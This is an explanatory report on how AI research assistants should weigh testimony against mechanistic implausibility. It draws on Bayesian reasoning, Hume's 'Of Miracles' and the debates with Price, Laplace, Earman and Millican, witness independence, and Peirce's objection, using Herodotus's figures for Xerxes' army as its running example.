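# Can AI research assistants weigh testimony against mechanistic implausibility?

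## The question and the ideas it needs

Testimony is any report, by a person or a document such as a web page or news article, that something is or was so. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out that people cannot do without it, because nobody has the time or the means to master every subject alone. But some reports describe things that, given everything else people know, could hardly have happened, and historians and philosophers have long disputed when such implausibility should override repeated reports. The same problem now faces AI research assistants, language models that search for sources, read them and write a conclusion.

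The size of the army with which King Xerxes invaded Greece in 480 BC is a good example. Herodotus, in his *Histories* (1920 translation), counted 2,641,610 fighting men on the Persian side. He assumed there were at least as many servants and supply crew, which brought the total to 5,283,220. According to an inscription over the Greek dead at Thermopylae, which Herodotus copied out, four thousand men fought three million. Isocrates, in his *Panathenaicus* (1929 translation), an Athenian speech of the following century, gives a land force of five million, 700,000 of them fighters. Ctesias, a Greek physician at the Persian court, gave a lower figure of 800,000, in a passage that van Wees (2022) reproduces. But Delbrück (1913), in *Numbers in History*, calculated that the last men of such a huge army would only have been leaving Susa, beyond the Tigris, when the first reached Thermopylae.

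An AI research assistant may find both Herodotus's figures for the Persian army and Delbrück's rejection of them. Far more sources support a figure in the millions, so an assistant that counts sources would answer "about five million", which is wrong. It would also be wrong to reject the invasion along with the number. Delbrück himself rejected the figures but still trusted Herodotus about where the battles took place and which way the Persians marched. A good answer accepts that the invasion happened, rejects the millions and leaves the army's true size open, since modern estimates range from a few tens of thousands of men to several hundred thousand.

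### What the model brings and what it finds

During training, a language model processes a vast amount of text and stores much of the content in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If the model is asked whether five million men could have marched to Greece and is given no documents, its answer comes from these parameters. In this report, a model's "belief" means only the probability it gives to an answer. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, measured belief this way by asking a model a yes-or-no question, recording the probability of "yes", and then repeating the question with retrieved documents supplied.

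The model finds the documents by running its own search. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces this search to three actions: query a search engine, fetch a page, or stop. The model chooses each action based on everything it has read so far. A survey, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), finds that research assistants, including commercial products such as OpenAI Deep Research, increasingly share one loop: plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. That loop has no separate step for weighing testimony against its implausibility, so if assistants do this at all, they do it while updating and synthesizing.

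So in the Xerxes problem, a model's sense of what is plausible (how far men walk in a day, how much water a horse drinks) comes mostly from training, and the testimony comes mostly from the documents. But either can come from the other source. A search may turn up Delbrück's arithmetic, for example. And Herodotus's millions appear in so many books and web pages that a model may have absorbed them in training, in which case finding Herodotus again adds no evidence, although it looks like a new report.

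Researchers call a clash between what a text says and what a model learned in training a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a simple example: a text that puts the capital of France in London, followed by a factual question. According to the same paper, models in earlier experiments often stuck to what they had learned in training. Models can also follow the text instead. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) give the example of a search engine that advised users in May 2024 to add glue to pizza sauce, repeating a joke from a forum thread it had retrieved.

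Pham Van and Tran then created this situation deliberately. They took questions that two models could answer correctly unaided and supplied each question with a set of facts in which the answer was wrong. The models now gave the right answer only 8% of the time (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) and 12% of the time (Llama-3.1-8B). The Llama model gave a wrong answer in only about a fifth of these cases and mostly declined to answer, so the supplied facts had usually displaced a correct belief without replacing it with a false one. When the researchers had the models write down what they knew about the supplied facts before answering, the share of right answers rose to 67% for Qwen and 32% for Llama, so the models still had a good part of the knowledge.

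Pham Van and Tran show that no fixed rule, such as always trusting the documents or always trusting the model's training, can work everywhere. As the share of reliable documents changes, a fixed rule's score moves along a straight line between its score on good documents and its score on bad ones. A decision-maker who knows the share can switch policy as it changes, and so does at least as well at every point, and better wherever the fixed rule is not the best choice. The size of the disagreement between the document and the model doesn't show which is wrong, because it is the same in either case. One existing method, AdaCAD, relies more on the document the more the two disagree. On questions that the Llama model could answer alone, it gave wrong answers for 70% of the bad documents with AdaCAD, against 20% without it. Deciding which to trust requires knowing how often documents of this sort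 are right, and something about the particular case.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. In the wording of Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation, the rule comes to one multiplication:

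posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the prior probability, which is how likely the claim is before considering the testimony in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds express the posterior probability, which is how likely the claim is after considering the testimony.

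Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, and a report arrives that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying 1/99 by 20 gives odds of about 0.2. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, which here is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. The report has greatly raised the probability, but the claim is still probably false. A reader could go wrong by ignoring the report and staying at 1%, or by ignoring the starting odds and jumping to 90%.

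People most easily misjudge the likelihood ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A report that fits a claim therefore supports it only to the extent that the same report would have been less likely if the claim were false. Delbrück's case against Herodotus uses this reasoning as well as arithmetic. He observed that nothing pleases a people more than the story of a small army beating a large one, and the Swiss told such stories about their wars with Burgundy although documents show that the Swiss were the larger side. If victorious Greeks would have talked of millions whether or not millions came, their talk has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

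When there is more than one report, it matters whether they are independent. Reports are independent if their errors have no shared cause, and each then adds its full weight. If a second, independent witness with a ratio of 20 supports the claim in the example, the odds go up by another factor of 20, to about 4, and the probability rises to 80%. If the second witness merely repeated the first, the probability stays at 17%. Reports that descend from one origin in this way have a common source, and together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports. The ancient figures for Xerxes' army may well have a common source. Book and Sword's *The Number Problem in the Persian Wars 480-479 BCE* (2019) translates part of a 1932 study by Robert von Fischer, a retired Bavarian general, who supposed that inflated numbers passed from mouth to mouth in Greece for a generation before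 Herodotus collected them.

The arithmetic about the marching column belongs in the prior odds. It gives the claim mechanistic implausibility, which is improbability based on what people know about how things work. This can come from a known obstacle, a physical law or practical limit that the reported event would have had to break, such as the length of a column on a narrow road. It can also come from a missing mechanism, meaning that nobody knows how the event could have happened, as when a folk remedy seems to work. Many improbable claims have no mechanistic implausibility. For example, a given stranger is unlikely to have been born on 29 February, but nothing we know about how the world works rules it out.

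### Credulity, dismissiveness and sound judgement

Here, weighing testimony soundly means raising or lowering belief by about as much as the evidence warrants. Credulity is believing a report more than the evidence warrants, and dismissiveness is believing it less than the evidence warrants because it seems implausible. Both are judged by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the report turned out to be true. For example, someone who doubted a thinly supported report was not dismissive, even if the report later proved true.

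The amount by which a belief moves is therefore not enough to identify either failure. Naphade found that larger models shift less when they see documents, but this does not necessarily show stubbornness. The documents for a typical question split almost evenly between yes and no, and evenly split evidence may warrant very little movement. In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model of the main comparison, the average probability of "yes" went from 0.681 without documents to 0.688 with them. That average also hides changes on individual questions, since the model's answer flipped on 12% of them. Showing that a model doubts strange reports is not enough either, because a model that doubts everything does that too. A test should measure discernment, the ability to believe true reports more than false ones, which it can separate statistically from a general leaning towards belief or doubt.

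Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring the merging itself. They gave models problems with checkable answers, recorded the probability each model assigned to various answers, and then supplied one answer as if it came from a user or a software tool. They describe the result using a version of Bayes' rule in which the prior odds are raised to a power, called the prior weight. A weight of 1 gives the standard Bayes' rule. The nine models they tested on arithmetic had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so all nine gave too little weight to their prior odds.

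Such a discount can change the posterior probability substantially. In the earlier example, with prior odds of 1 to 99 and evidence worth a factor of 20, Bayes' rule gives 17%. Giving the prior a weight of 0.65 raises this to about 50%, and a weight of 0.20 raises it to about 89%. These figures are illustrative. In the experiment, the weight was lower in every model when the answer arrived as the output of a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it arrived as a user's remark (0.30 to 0.85). This matters for research assistants because their search results normally arrive as tool output.

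A model may also be good at each part of the judgement but fail to put the parts together. Kawada and Kellis tested for this by asking models, in separate trials, to solve a problem alone, to judge whether a proposed answer was right, and to solve the same problem with the proposed answer supplied. Some of the problems were logic puzzles whose solutions had to satisfy a list of conditions, so a model could check a proposal just by going down the list. Across twelve models, when a model was given as evidence a proposal it had rejected when judging, it adopted that proposal as its own answer in 93 to 100% of cases. One model rejected every faulty proposal and then adopted every one. All twelve were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the largest Llama models among them had 70 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026. But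 any model could reject a claim when asked to judge it and still rely on it elsewhere. For example, an assistant could correctly explain, when asked, why five million men cannot march down one road, and still put that figure in its report.

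## When a report can outweigh an improbability

To judge how a language model weighs strange reports, we need a standard of sound weighing. The best-known candidate is a rule from "Of Miracles", a section of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Philosophers still disagree about what the rule means and whether it is correct, but their dispute has made it much clearer when a report can outweigh an improbability.

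### Hume's argument

Millican's *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2025) follows Hume's argument paragraph by paragraph. The argument's first premise is that experience is our only guide to matters of fact, so a wise person believes things in proportion to the evidence of experience. Mixed evidence supports only what Hume called a "probability", while evidence that is extensive and has no exceptions is what he called a "proof". Unlike a proof in geometry, a proof in this sense can be stronger or weaker, and a stronger one can defeat it.

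The second premise is that testimony also gets its authority from experience. People trust witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts. They have also learned the signs of a bad report, such as witnesses who contradict each other or have a doubtful character. Hume added that the strangeness of an event counts against a report of it, because experience of the world then conflicts with experience of witnesses.

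Laws of nature rest on uniform experience. It is unusual for a man who seems healthy to die suddenly, but people have often seen it happen. Hume wrote that nobody has ever seen a dead man come back to life. He defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, so every miracle has, by definition, a proof against it as strong as any argument from experience can be.

A report of a miracle sets one body of experience against another, and we should follow the stronger. Hume's maxim is that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". If someone told him that a dead man had revived, he would ask which was less likely, that the event had happened or that the speaker was lying or mistaken, and he would reject the less likely one.

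The maxim sets a condition for belief but leaves open whether any testimony meets it. Hume sometimes made the stronger claim that none ever could. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), points out that early editions of the essay said that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to" a probability. In 1768 Hume changed this to "has ever amounted to", which is only a claim about the historical record. He also imagined a miracle that testimony could establish, eight days of darkness over the whole earth, if the reports were widespread and agreed. But he refused to allow this for any miracle used to found a religion. The maxim and the stronger claim need separate treatment because someone can accept the maxim and reject the stronger claim.

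### Price's lottery and Laplace's urns

Richard Price, a minister who also wrote on probability and insurance, attacked the maxim in 1767. Earman (1993) retells one of his examples in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*. A newspaper reports that ticket number 11,423 has won a lottery with a million tickets. The prior probability that this ticket wins is one in a million, and newspapers make mistakes far more often than that. A false report would therefore be less "miraculous" than the win, so by the maxim readers should not believe the report, although they do believe such reports and are right to.

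Everyday news can also be believable when it reports something improbable. Millican's *Earman on Hume on Miracles* uses the example of the 1967 Grand National, a British horse race that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, won after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Suppose that one in twenty BBC announcements contained an error. That chance is much larger than the prior probability of this horse winning in this way, yet listeners were right to believe the radio.

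Price concluded that improbability as such does not weaken testimony, but this can't be right in general either. He thought that if a witness is right nine times in ten, whatever that witness honestly reports has a probability of nine in ten, however unlikely it was beforehand. On that view, the difficulty of marching five million men to Greece would not count against Herodotus's report at all.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed where Price was right and where he was wrong. Laplace's *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies* (1814), a chapter of his essay on probability, compares two urns. The first holds a thousand numbers, from which someone draws one. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it was number 79. This announcement can come about in two ways:

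- Number 79 came out and the witness told the truth. The probability is 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000.
- Another number came out, the witness spoke falsely, and of the 999 numbers still in the urn he happened to name 79. The probability is 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999 = 1/10,000.

The first way is nine times as probable as the second, so the probability that 79 really came out is 9/(9 + 1), or 9/10. This equals the witness's reliability, as Price said it would.

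The second urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball. The same witness announces that the white ball came out. Again there are two ways:

- The white ball came out and the witness told the truth. The probability is 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000, as before.
- A black ball came out and the witness spoke falsely. The probability is 999/1,000 × 1/10 = 999/10,000.

The factor of 1/999 drops out because a witness who misreports a black ball can only say it was white. The probability that the white ball came out is therefore 9/(9 + 999) = 9/1,008, or about 0.9%. With a million balls in the urn, it would be 9 in 1,000,008.

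The odds form of Bayes' rule shows what makes the difference:

| | "It was number 79" | "It was the white ball" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of this report if the claim is true | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Chance of this report if the claim is false | 1/9,990 | 1/10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8,991 | 9 |
| Posterior probability | 90% | 0.9% |

The witness is equally reliable and the event equally improbable in both cases, but one report is 999 times as strong as the other as evidence. So to decide whether to believe a report, one has to know how likely the witness was to make that particular report if it were false, as well as how often the witness is right and how unlikely the event was.

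In a variant of his first urn example, Laplace changes only how often the witness names 79 when he lies. Suppose the witness has bet on 79, so that he names it in one lie out of nine instead of one in 999. The probability that 79 was drawn then drops from 90% to 7.5%, although he lies no more often than before. Earman notes that Price had already seen part of this, admitting that improbable events can affect the credibility of testimony by tempting people to deceive.

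Real reports can resemble either urn. Earman considers a report that a man walked across a lake. If every false report starts from the same sight, an empty lake, the case is like the black and white balls. If false reports could start from many different sights, each likely to produce a different story, the case is more like the lottery. Errors can also be more likely in one direction than the other. Millican observes that someone looking across a foggy Scottish loch at twilight is not equally likely to mistake a log for a monster and a monster for a log.

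Herodotus's exact figure for Xerxes' army, 2,641,610 fighting men, resembles a reported lottery number, since anyone inventing a figure could have chosen countless others. But the disputed question is whether the army numbered in the millions. Greeks had a motive to exaggerate, as Delbrück observed, and many different inflated figures would have supported the same false conclusion. On that question, the report is much closer to a claim that someone drew the only white ball from an urn of black ones, and the figure's precision adds little to its credibility.

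### Whether the maxim is trivial or wrong

Earman, a philosopher of science, thinks that Hume's essay fails altogether, and he presents its defenders with a dilemma. Write M for the miracle and t for the testimony that it happened. P(M | t) is then the probability of the miracle once the testimony is known, and P(not-M | t) is the probability that the testimony is false. If the maxim compares these two, it requires that

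P(M | t) > P(not-M | t)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this only means that P(M | t) is above one half. On this reading of the maxim, testimony makes a miracle credible only if it makes the miracle more likely than not. That is true, but it does not help us decide whether any testimony does so. Hume's contemporary George Campbell complained that the maxim was a certain truth of the least possible significance. Other readings give the maxim more content, but Earman argues that they make it false, and Price's lottery is a counterexample to one of them.

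Millican replies that Earman has overlooked the words "of such a kind". Hume first assessed a kind of testimony by the number, character and manner of the witnesses, leaving aside what they reported. He then weighed the result against the improbability of the event, leaving aside the testimony. Let f be the chance that testimony of this kind is false, and m the prior probability of the event. The event happens and the witness reports it truly with probability m(1 − f). It does not happen and the witness falsely reports it with probability (1 − m)f. Belief is warranted when the first is larger:

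m(1 − f) > (1 − m)f

Multiplying out and cancelling mf from both sides leaves m > f. This means the testimony must be less likely to be false than the event is to have happened, which is what Hume wrote.

On this reading the maxim is far from trivial, as a medical example from Millican shows. A genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it is wrong one time in a thousand, whether or not the person has the condition. Among a billion people, 1,000 have the condition and 999 of them test positive, but so do 999,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Most people would guess a very high chance, because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with spotting it more than two centuries before they did.

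However, the derivation works only if a false report can take just one form, as with a yes-or-no test or Laplace's black and white balls. A report of the white ball would indeed probably be true if the witness erred less than once in a thousand times. Hume's maxim fails in a lottery, where a false report can name any of the losing tickets. Millican calculates in his 2025 chapter that the maxim is wrong by a factor of 999 in a lottery with a thousand tickets, and by a factor of 3 in a draw with four possible results. He therefore saves the maxim from being trivial, but concedes that it is false in general.

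Millican proposes a repaired version, in which testimony cannot make an initially improbable event more likely than not unless a false report of that event, supposing it did not happen, would be less probable than the event itself. This gives the right answer for both urns. A false report of number 79 has a probability of 1/9,990, below the draw's own probability of 1/1,000, so the report can be credible. A false report of the white ball has a probability of 1/10, far above 1/1,000, so that report cannot be.

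The repaired maxim follows from Bayes' rule with one extra assumption, that the probability of the event is lower than the probability that it would go unreported if it happened. The maxim is only a minimum requirement, so a report can meet it and still leave the event unlikely, for instance if witnesses would probably have kept quiet had the event happened.

Earman had considered the same comparison as a possible reading of Hume and found it close to a necessary condition for belief. So he and Millican agree on nearly all the mathematics but disagree about how much credit Hume deserves, since Earman thinks everyone in the eighteenth-century debate already knew that miracles needed very strong evidence.

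Others doubt that either of them has understood Hume. Gosiewski (2024), in *Hume's Maxim and Accepting Testimonies of Miracles*, objects that any way of sorting testimony into kinds is arbitrary, since five witnesses might be fully credible, half credible or anything in between. Vanderburgh, in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, rejects the use of formulas, arguing that Hume's idea of evidence was not mathematical and belonged to a tradition going back to Roman law. Both objections are good reasons to be cautious about what Hume meant, but neither affects the calculation for the urns. A standard for judging readers of testimony can use the repaired maxim even if Hume would not have recognized it.

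Applying the repaired maxim requires knowing something about how false reports arise. Hume explained some of this in the second part of his essay, where he argued that people enjoy surprise and wonder, like to pass on stories that cause them, and sometimes lie for a cause they think holy. Earman accepts the point for many religious witnesses. If the prior probability of a miracle is one in a hundred million, then enthusiasts surely report miracles falsely more often than that. But he adds in his later book that some witnesses might very rarely be fooled, such as people who thought that faith should not depend on miracles and were determined to keep false ones out of the record.

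### Why the prior cannot be zero

Everything so far assumes that the event has a nonzero probability before any testimony. If the prior is zero, the prior odds are also zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. The stronger claim, that no testimony could ever suffice, would then follow.

Earman reads Hume's "proof" against miracles as claiming that uniform experience gives a law of nature a probability of 1, and so any exception to it a probability of 0. He objects that we could then never learn that a supposed law was wrong. Physicists have observed vast numbers of protons and have never confirmed that one decayed, but they still spend time and money looking for a decay. The search would make no sense if they gave decay a probability of 0, because no result could then change their minds. Hume's own example of an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost raises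 the same difficulty.

Price had also argued against certainty of this kind. He imagined a solid object that had landed on the same face in a million throws. Under the rule he used, the chance that it lands on that face again is 1,000,001 in 1,000,002, which is still short of certainty.

It is uncertain whether Hume meant a prior of zero. He dismissed many witnesses to miracles among the Jansenists, a Catholic movement, by appealing to the "absolute impossibility" of what they described. But in a letter of 1761 he wrote that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker one. Millican complains that Earman quotes this letter without the crucial clause. Earman does leave it out at one point, but he quotes it a few pages later and accepts its implication that if one proof can outweigh another, uniform experience gives a law a high probability that stays below 1. Millican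 and Earman therefore both reject a prior of zero.

If an event's prior probability is above zero, sufficiently good testimony could in principle make it probable. Earman notes that for any witness who sometimes errs, some stories are so improbable that this witness's word should not make them more likely than not. It does not follow that some stories are so improbable that no possible witness could establish them. To make it probable that the white ball was drawn from an urn of a million, a witness would need to err less than once in a million times. Perhaps no single person is that reliable, but several independent witnesses together might be.

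A low prior does not by itself make a report worthless. The philosopher Robert Fogelin, however, defended Hume with the example of Henry, who tells so many stories about chance meetings with celebrities that his friends stop believing any of them. Fogelin thought the combined improbability of the stories destroyed Henry's credibility, and that the improbability of a miracle would do the same to a witness who reported one.

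McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, answers him with a calculation. Suppose that each meeting has a prior probability of 1%, that there is also a 1% chance that Henry is a liar, and that he tells a story with probability 80% if he is a liar or if the meeting took place, and never otherwise. After the first story, the probability of the meeting rises from 1% to about 50%, and so does the probability that he is a liar. A second story raises the probability that he is a liar to about 99% and cuts that of the first meeting to about 2%, because each story supports only one meeting but all of them support the idea that Henry makes things up. A single report of something improbable, by contrast, can make us both more suspicious of the witness and more inclined to think that the event happened.

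### Whether a broken law of nature is a special case

If the prior must be above zero, the remaining dispute is over how low it should be for an event that would break a law of nature. Laplace thought it should be lower than for almost any coincidence. He asked readers to imagine a hundred thrown dice all landing on the same face, which has a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power of 77. We would not believe a man who told us this, but if we saw it ourselves and had checked carefully for trickery, we would accept it rather than suppose that the laws of vision had failed. Laplace concluded that only an "immense weight of testimonies" could establish a suspension of natural laws.

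Earman replies that once the prior is above zero, a miracle differs only in degree from a merely astonishing event, so it is unclear why testimony could establish the astonishing event but never the miracle. Schmitt (2012), in *Hume on Miracles*, accuses Hume of assuming what he needed to prove. Our experience shows that nature is regular, but a world with a few exceptions would look regular too, and the reports Hume wanted to dismiss are of such exceptions.

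Millican argues in a 2025 chapter that counting all the people who stayed dead does not answer Christians who believe in the resurrection. They agree with Hume that the dead stay dead, and need this to be a law of nature, since otherwise the resurrection would not be a miracle. But they think God suspended the law once, and nobody claims that God intervened in the other cases. Millican thinks the real ground for rejecting miracle reports is that there is no good evidence of supernatural intervention anywhere. He would change his mind if the stars visibly moved to spell out a verse of the New Testament in Greek, and independent reports of this reached England by ship from every inhabited land.

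This seems right about where the disagreement lies, but ordinary experience still matters. Even someone who believes in a god able to intervene can learn from the record how rarely intervention happens. Millican grants this when he says that a lack of evidence for particular interventions would point to a god who could intervene but does not. The prior for a miracle thus depends on what else a person believes. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, quoted by McGrew, says that an intervention is "on the cards" for people who already believe in a god, and very improbable for those who do not.

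Most implausible reports don't claim that the laws of nature were suspended. People who accept Herodotus's figures for the Persian army and people who doubt them agree that ordinary laws applied, so the difficulty of moving and supplying the army counts directly against the report. Weighing the report requires no special rule, only a low prior and an estimate of how readily Greeks would have told the same story about a smaller army.

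## Independent witnesses and Peirce's objection

Strange events often have more than one witness. If the witnesses are independent, the likelihood ratios of their reports multiply, so a few reports can outweigh a very low prior.

Suppose an event has prior odds of 1 to a million. Each witness reports it 99% of the time if it happened and 1% of the time if it did not, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 99. One report raises the odds to about 1 to 10,000, and a second raises them to about 1 to 100. A third makes the odds about even, and a fourth raises them to about 96 to 1, a probability of 99%. A much less likely event would not need many more witnesses. If the prior odds were 1 to a trillion, six witnesses would bring them to about even and a seventh to about 93 to 1.

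### How agreement adds up

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, turned this arithmetic against Hume in 1838. As Earman recounts, Babbage accepted Hume's maxim and argued that enough independent witnesses, each truthful more often than not, could always satisfy it. Earman restates the result using Bayes' rule. Let p be the chance that a witness reports the event if it happened, and q the chance that the witness reports it if it did not. If N equally good and independent witnesses all report it, then

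posterior odds = prior odds × (p/q)^N

When p is larger than q, the last term grows without limit as witnesses are added, so enough witnesses can make an event with any prior probability above zero arbitrarily close to certain. When p and q are equal, the reports don't change the odds, however many there are. When q is larger, each additional report makes the event less likely.

The witnesses do not have to be right most of the time. Excitable witnesses might report the event 60% of the time when it did not happen and 66% of the time when it did. Each report would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, but 145 independent reports would bring odds of 1 to a million up to about even. Laplace seems to have missed this because he assumed that q equals 1 − p, which makes testimony useless unless p is above one half. Earman suspects that the same assumption has kept many people from seeing how powerful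 independent testimony can be.

An anonymous essay that the Royal Society published in 1699 reached a similar conclusion by a less reliable route. Its author reasoned that if one report gives an event a probability of a, each further report removes the same fraction a of the doubt the earlier ones left, so N reports give a probability of 1 − (1 − a)^N. The statistician Karl Pearson later approved of this formula and derived it more simply, from the idea that the event fails to occur only if every witness lies. But Earman warns that it holds only in special circumstances. Suppose the witnesses' word is worthless, so that an event with a probability of one in a million still has that probability after one of them has spoken. The formula gives a probability of 63% after a million such witnesses, when it should still be one in a million.

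Witnesses are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the event happened, learning one witness's report would not help us predict another's. If a ship really came into port, honest people at the harbour will all say so, and their agreement does not make them dependent.

Sometimes each witness reports a different event of the same kind, as when many people each describe their own ghost. Earman shows that two such reports can make it more probable that at least one of the events happened than either report does alone, provided the witnesses are independent, each report has a ratio above 1, and one event would make the other more likely. But adding more such reports does not lead as reliably to near-certainty, because if all the earlier reports were false, the next event becomes harder to believe, and the next report has to be strong enough to make up for it.

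### The ceiling set by a shared cause

This changes if one cause could have produced all the reports. Suppose that, for the witnesses with a ratio of 99, there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a single deception makes them all report the event, whether or not it happened. The chance that they all report it is then at least 1 in 1,000 if the event did not happen, however many witnesses there are, and at most 1 if it did. The likelihood ratio of their joint testimony therefore cannot exceed 1,000, and no number of witnesses can raise the odds above about 1 to 1,000.

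| Witnesses who all report the event | Odds if they are independent | Odds with a 1-in-1,000 chance of shared deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 11,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 1,100 |
| 3 | about even | 1 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 96 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 10 | 90 trillion to 1 | 1 to 1,100 |

A 1-in-1,000 risk of deception barely affects the first report, lowering its ratio from 99 to 90, but by the third witness it matters more than everything else in the calculation.

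In the last row, the odds start to fall again. Even if the event happened, each honest witness has a 1% chance of failing to report it, so perfect agreement among a large group is surprising. If a thousand witnesses all reported the event, a shared deception would explain their agreement better than honest testimony would. The joint ratio would then be only about 1.04, and the odds would be back near 1 to a million.

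A second group of witnesses, whom the same deception could not have reached, would help far more than extra members of the first group. Six witnesses in one group leave the odds at about 1 to 1,000, but two separate groups of three, each with its own 1-in-1,000 risk of deception, make the odds about even. Investigating the deception would also help. If someone could show that its chance was one in a billion, the ceiling would rise to a billion.

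Earman faces this problem himself. He accepts the mathematics of multiple witnesses but does not believe the many Americans who say that aliens have abducted them. He will not set the prior at zero, because other stars have planets and some may have life. A very low prior does not justify his disbelief either, because enough independent witnesses would overcome it, and he would still not believe the story if a worldwide poll found hundreds of millions of people who said they had been abducted. He therefore doubts that the reports are independent. Many of these people draw similar captors and describe similar medical examinations, which he attributes to television and other media. He also doubts that their reports are any more likely if abductions happen than if they do not, though pieces of a flying saucer would change his mind.

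Keeping witnesses apart would not completely solve the problem, because their errors could share a cause other than a common source. Earman points out that human brains might be built in a way that produces such experiences, in which case people who had never met or watched the same programme could still make the same mistake.

The same reasoning partly explains a contrast in Hume's essay. He would have accepted worldwide reports of an imagined eight days of darkness, but he said he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had died and come back to life, even if her physicians, her whole court and Parliament said so. He thought "knavery and folly" were common enough to explain their testimony. One plot could involve an entire court, but hardly every nation on earth. This is a good reason to put a ceiling on the weight of the court's testimony, though it does not justify Hume's refusal to believe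 any testimony for a religious miracle.

### When errors are partly shared

Witnesses can also influence each other without all depending on one source. Suppose k people estimate the same quantity, such as the size of an army, and every pair of their errors has a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the errors always match. A standard statistical formula gives the number of independent estimates that would be worth as much:

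k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The formula comes from the variance of the average, which measures how widely the average scatters around the truth. If each error has variance σ², the average of k independent estimates has variance σ²/k. Correlation adds a term for each pair of errors, which raises the variance to σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the formula.

With a correlation ρ of 0.1, ten reports are worth about 5.3 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 9.2. The value can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 10. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of reports is worth less than two independent ones.

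These figures assume that the witnesses' errors are normally distributed, with an average of zero and the same spread for every witness. They also assume that the correlation between errors is the same for every pair of witnesses and doesn't depend on the truth. For a choice between two possible values, the formula then gives the growth of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so reports worth three independent ones have a typical likelihood ratio equal to the cube of a single report's.

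The formula can be badly misleading where these assumptions fail. In the deception example, the correlation between two witnesses' errors when the event did not happen is only about 0.09. With that correlation, the formula would make an unlimited number of witnesses equivalent to about 11 independent ones, more than enough to overcome odds of 1 to a million. In fact, their joint ratio of 1,000 is equivalent to about one and a half independent witnesses. The witnesses nearly always err separately, but once in a thousand times they all err together, and a mild influence that is always present could produce the same correlation coefficient. For a claim that many people repeat, the chance that they are all wrong together usually matters more than the average correlation.

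### Peirce's case against balancing likelihoods

The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce thought that historians should hardly ever weigh the credibility of witnesses against the improbability of their story. He attacked this method, which he called "balancing likelihoods", in a 1901 paper on drawing history from ancient documents. He traced it to Hume and accused German scholars of practising a cruder form of it. Notes in *Sobre la Lógica de la Extracción de la Historia* (2001), a Spanish translation of the paper, identify his main targets as Eduard Zeller and Christian August Brandis, who both wrote on Greek philosophy.

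Peirce corrected Hume's version of the mathematics, showed that the odds of independent arguments multiply, and agreed that the method works even when its conditions are only roughly met. He also showed that it can fail badly when they are not. In one example, an urn holds 168 boxes, 72 containing gold and 96 containing lead. A box containing gold is twice as likely to be heavy as one containing lead, and more than three times as likely to be yellow. Multiplying these ratios by the prior odds gives odds of 5 to 1 that a heavy yellow box contains gold. But of the 29 boxes that are both heavy and yellow, 15 contain gold and 14 contain lead, so the true odds are almost even. The multiplication fails because the two signs are not independent. Most of the yellow gold boxes are light, while most of the yellow lead boxes are heavy.

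Peirce argued that ancient witnesses are seldom independent, because whatever misled one probably misled the others. He called this the most obvious objection but not the most important. One can answer it by calculating the chance of all the reports together, as in the deception example, instead of multiplying their separate ratios. This requires estimating how likely a shared cause is, and for ancient texts the estimate may be little better than a guess.

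Peirce thought it a more serious problem that the testimony also depends on how probable the story is. Greek and Roman writers mostly told a story because it was marvellous, so ancient history is almost a list of the unlikely things that happened. He concluded that improbability counts for almost nothing against a story unless it makes the story absolutely incredible. For example, three ancient authorities wrote that Pythagoras had a golden thigh. Peirce would have let critics reject a solid metal thigh on a leg of flesh by the balancing method, but he objected to their ignoring the story altogether.

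A story can also spread because it is plausible. Peirce counted more than a dozen ancient authorities who said that the mathematician Thales fell into a ditch while showing an old woman the constellations. Zeller could not believe that Thales was so impractical. Peirce replied that the story suits a philosopher perfectly, and that if it is false, so many writers must have repeated it because it fits so well.

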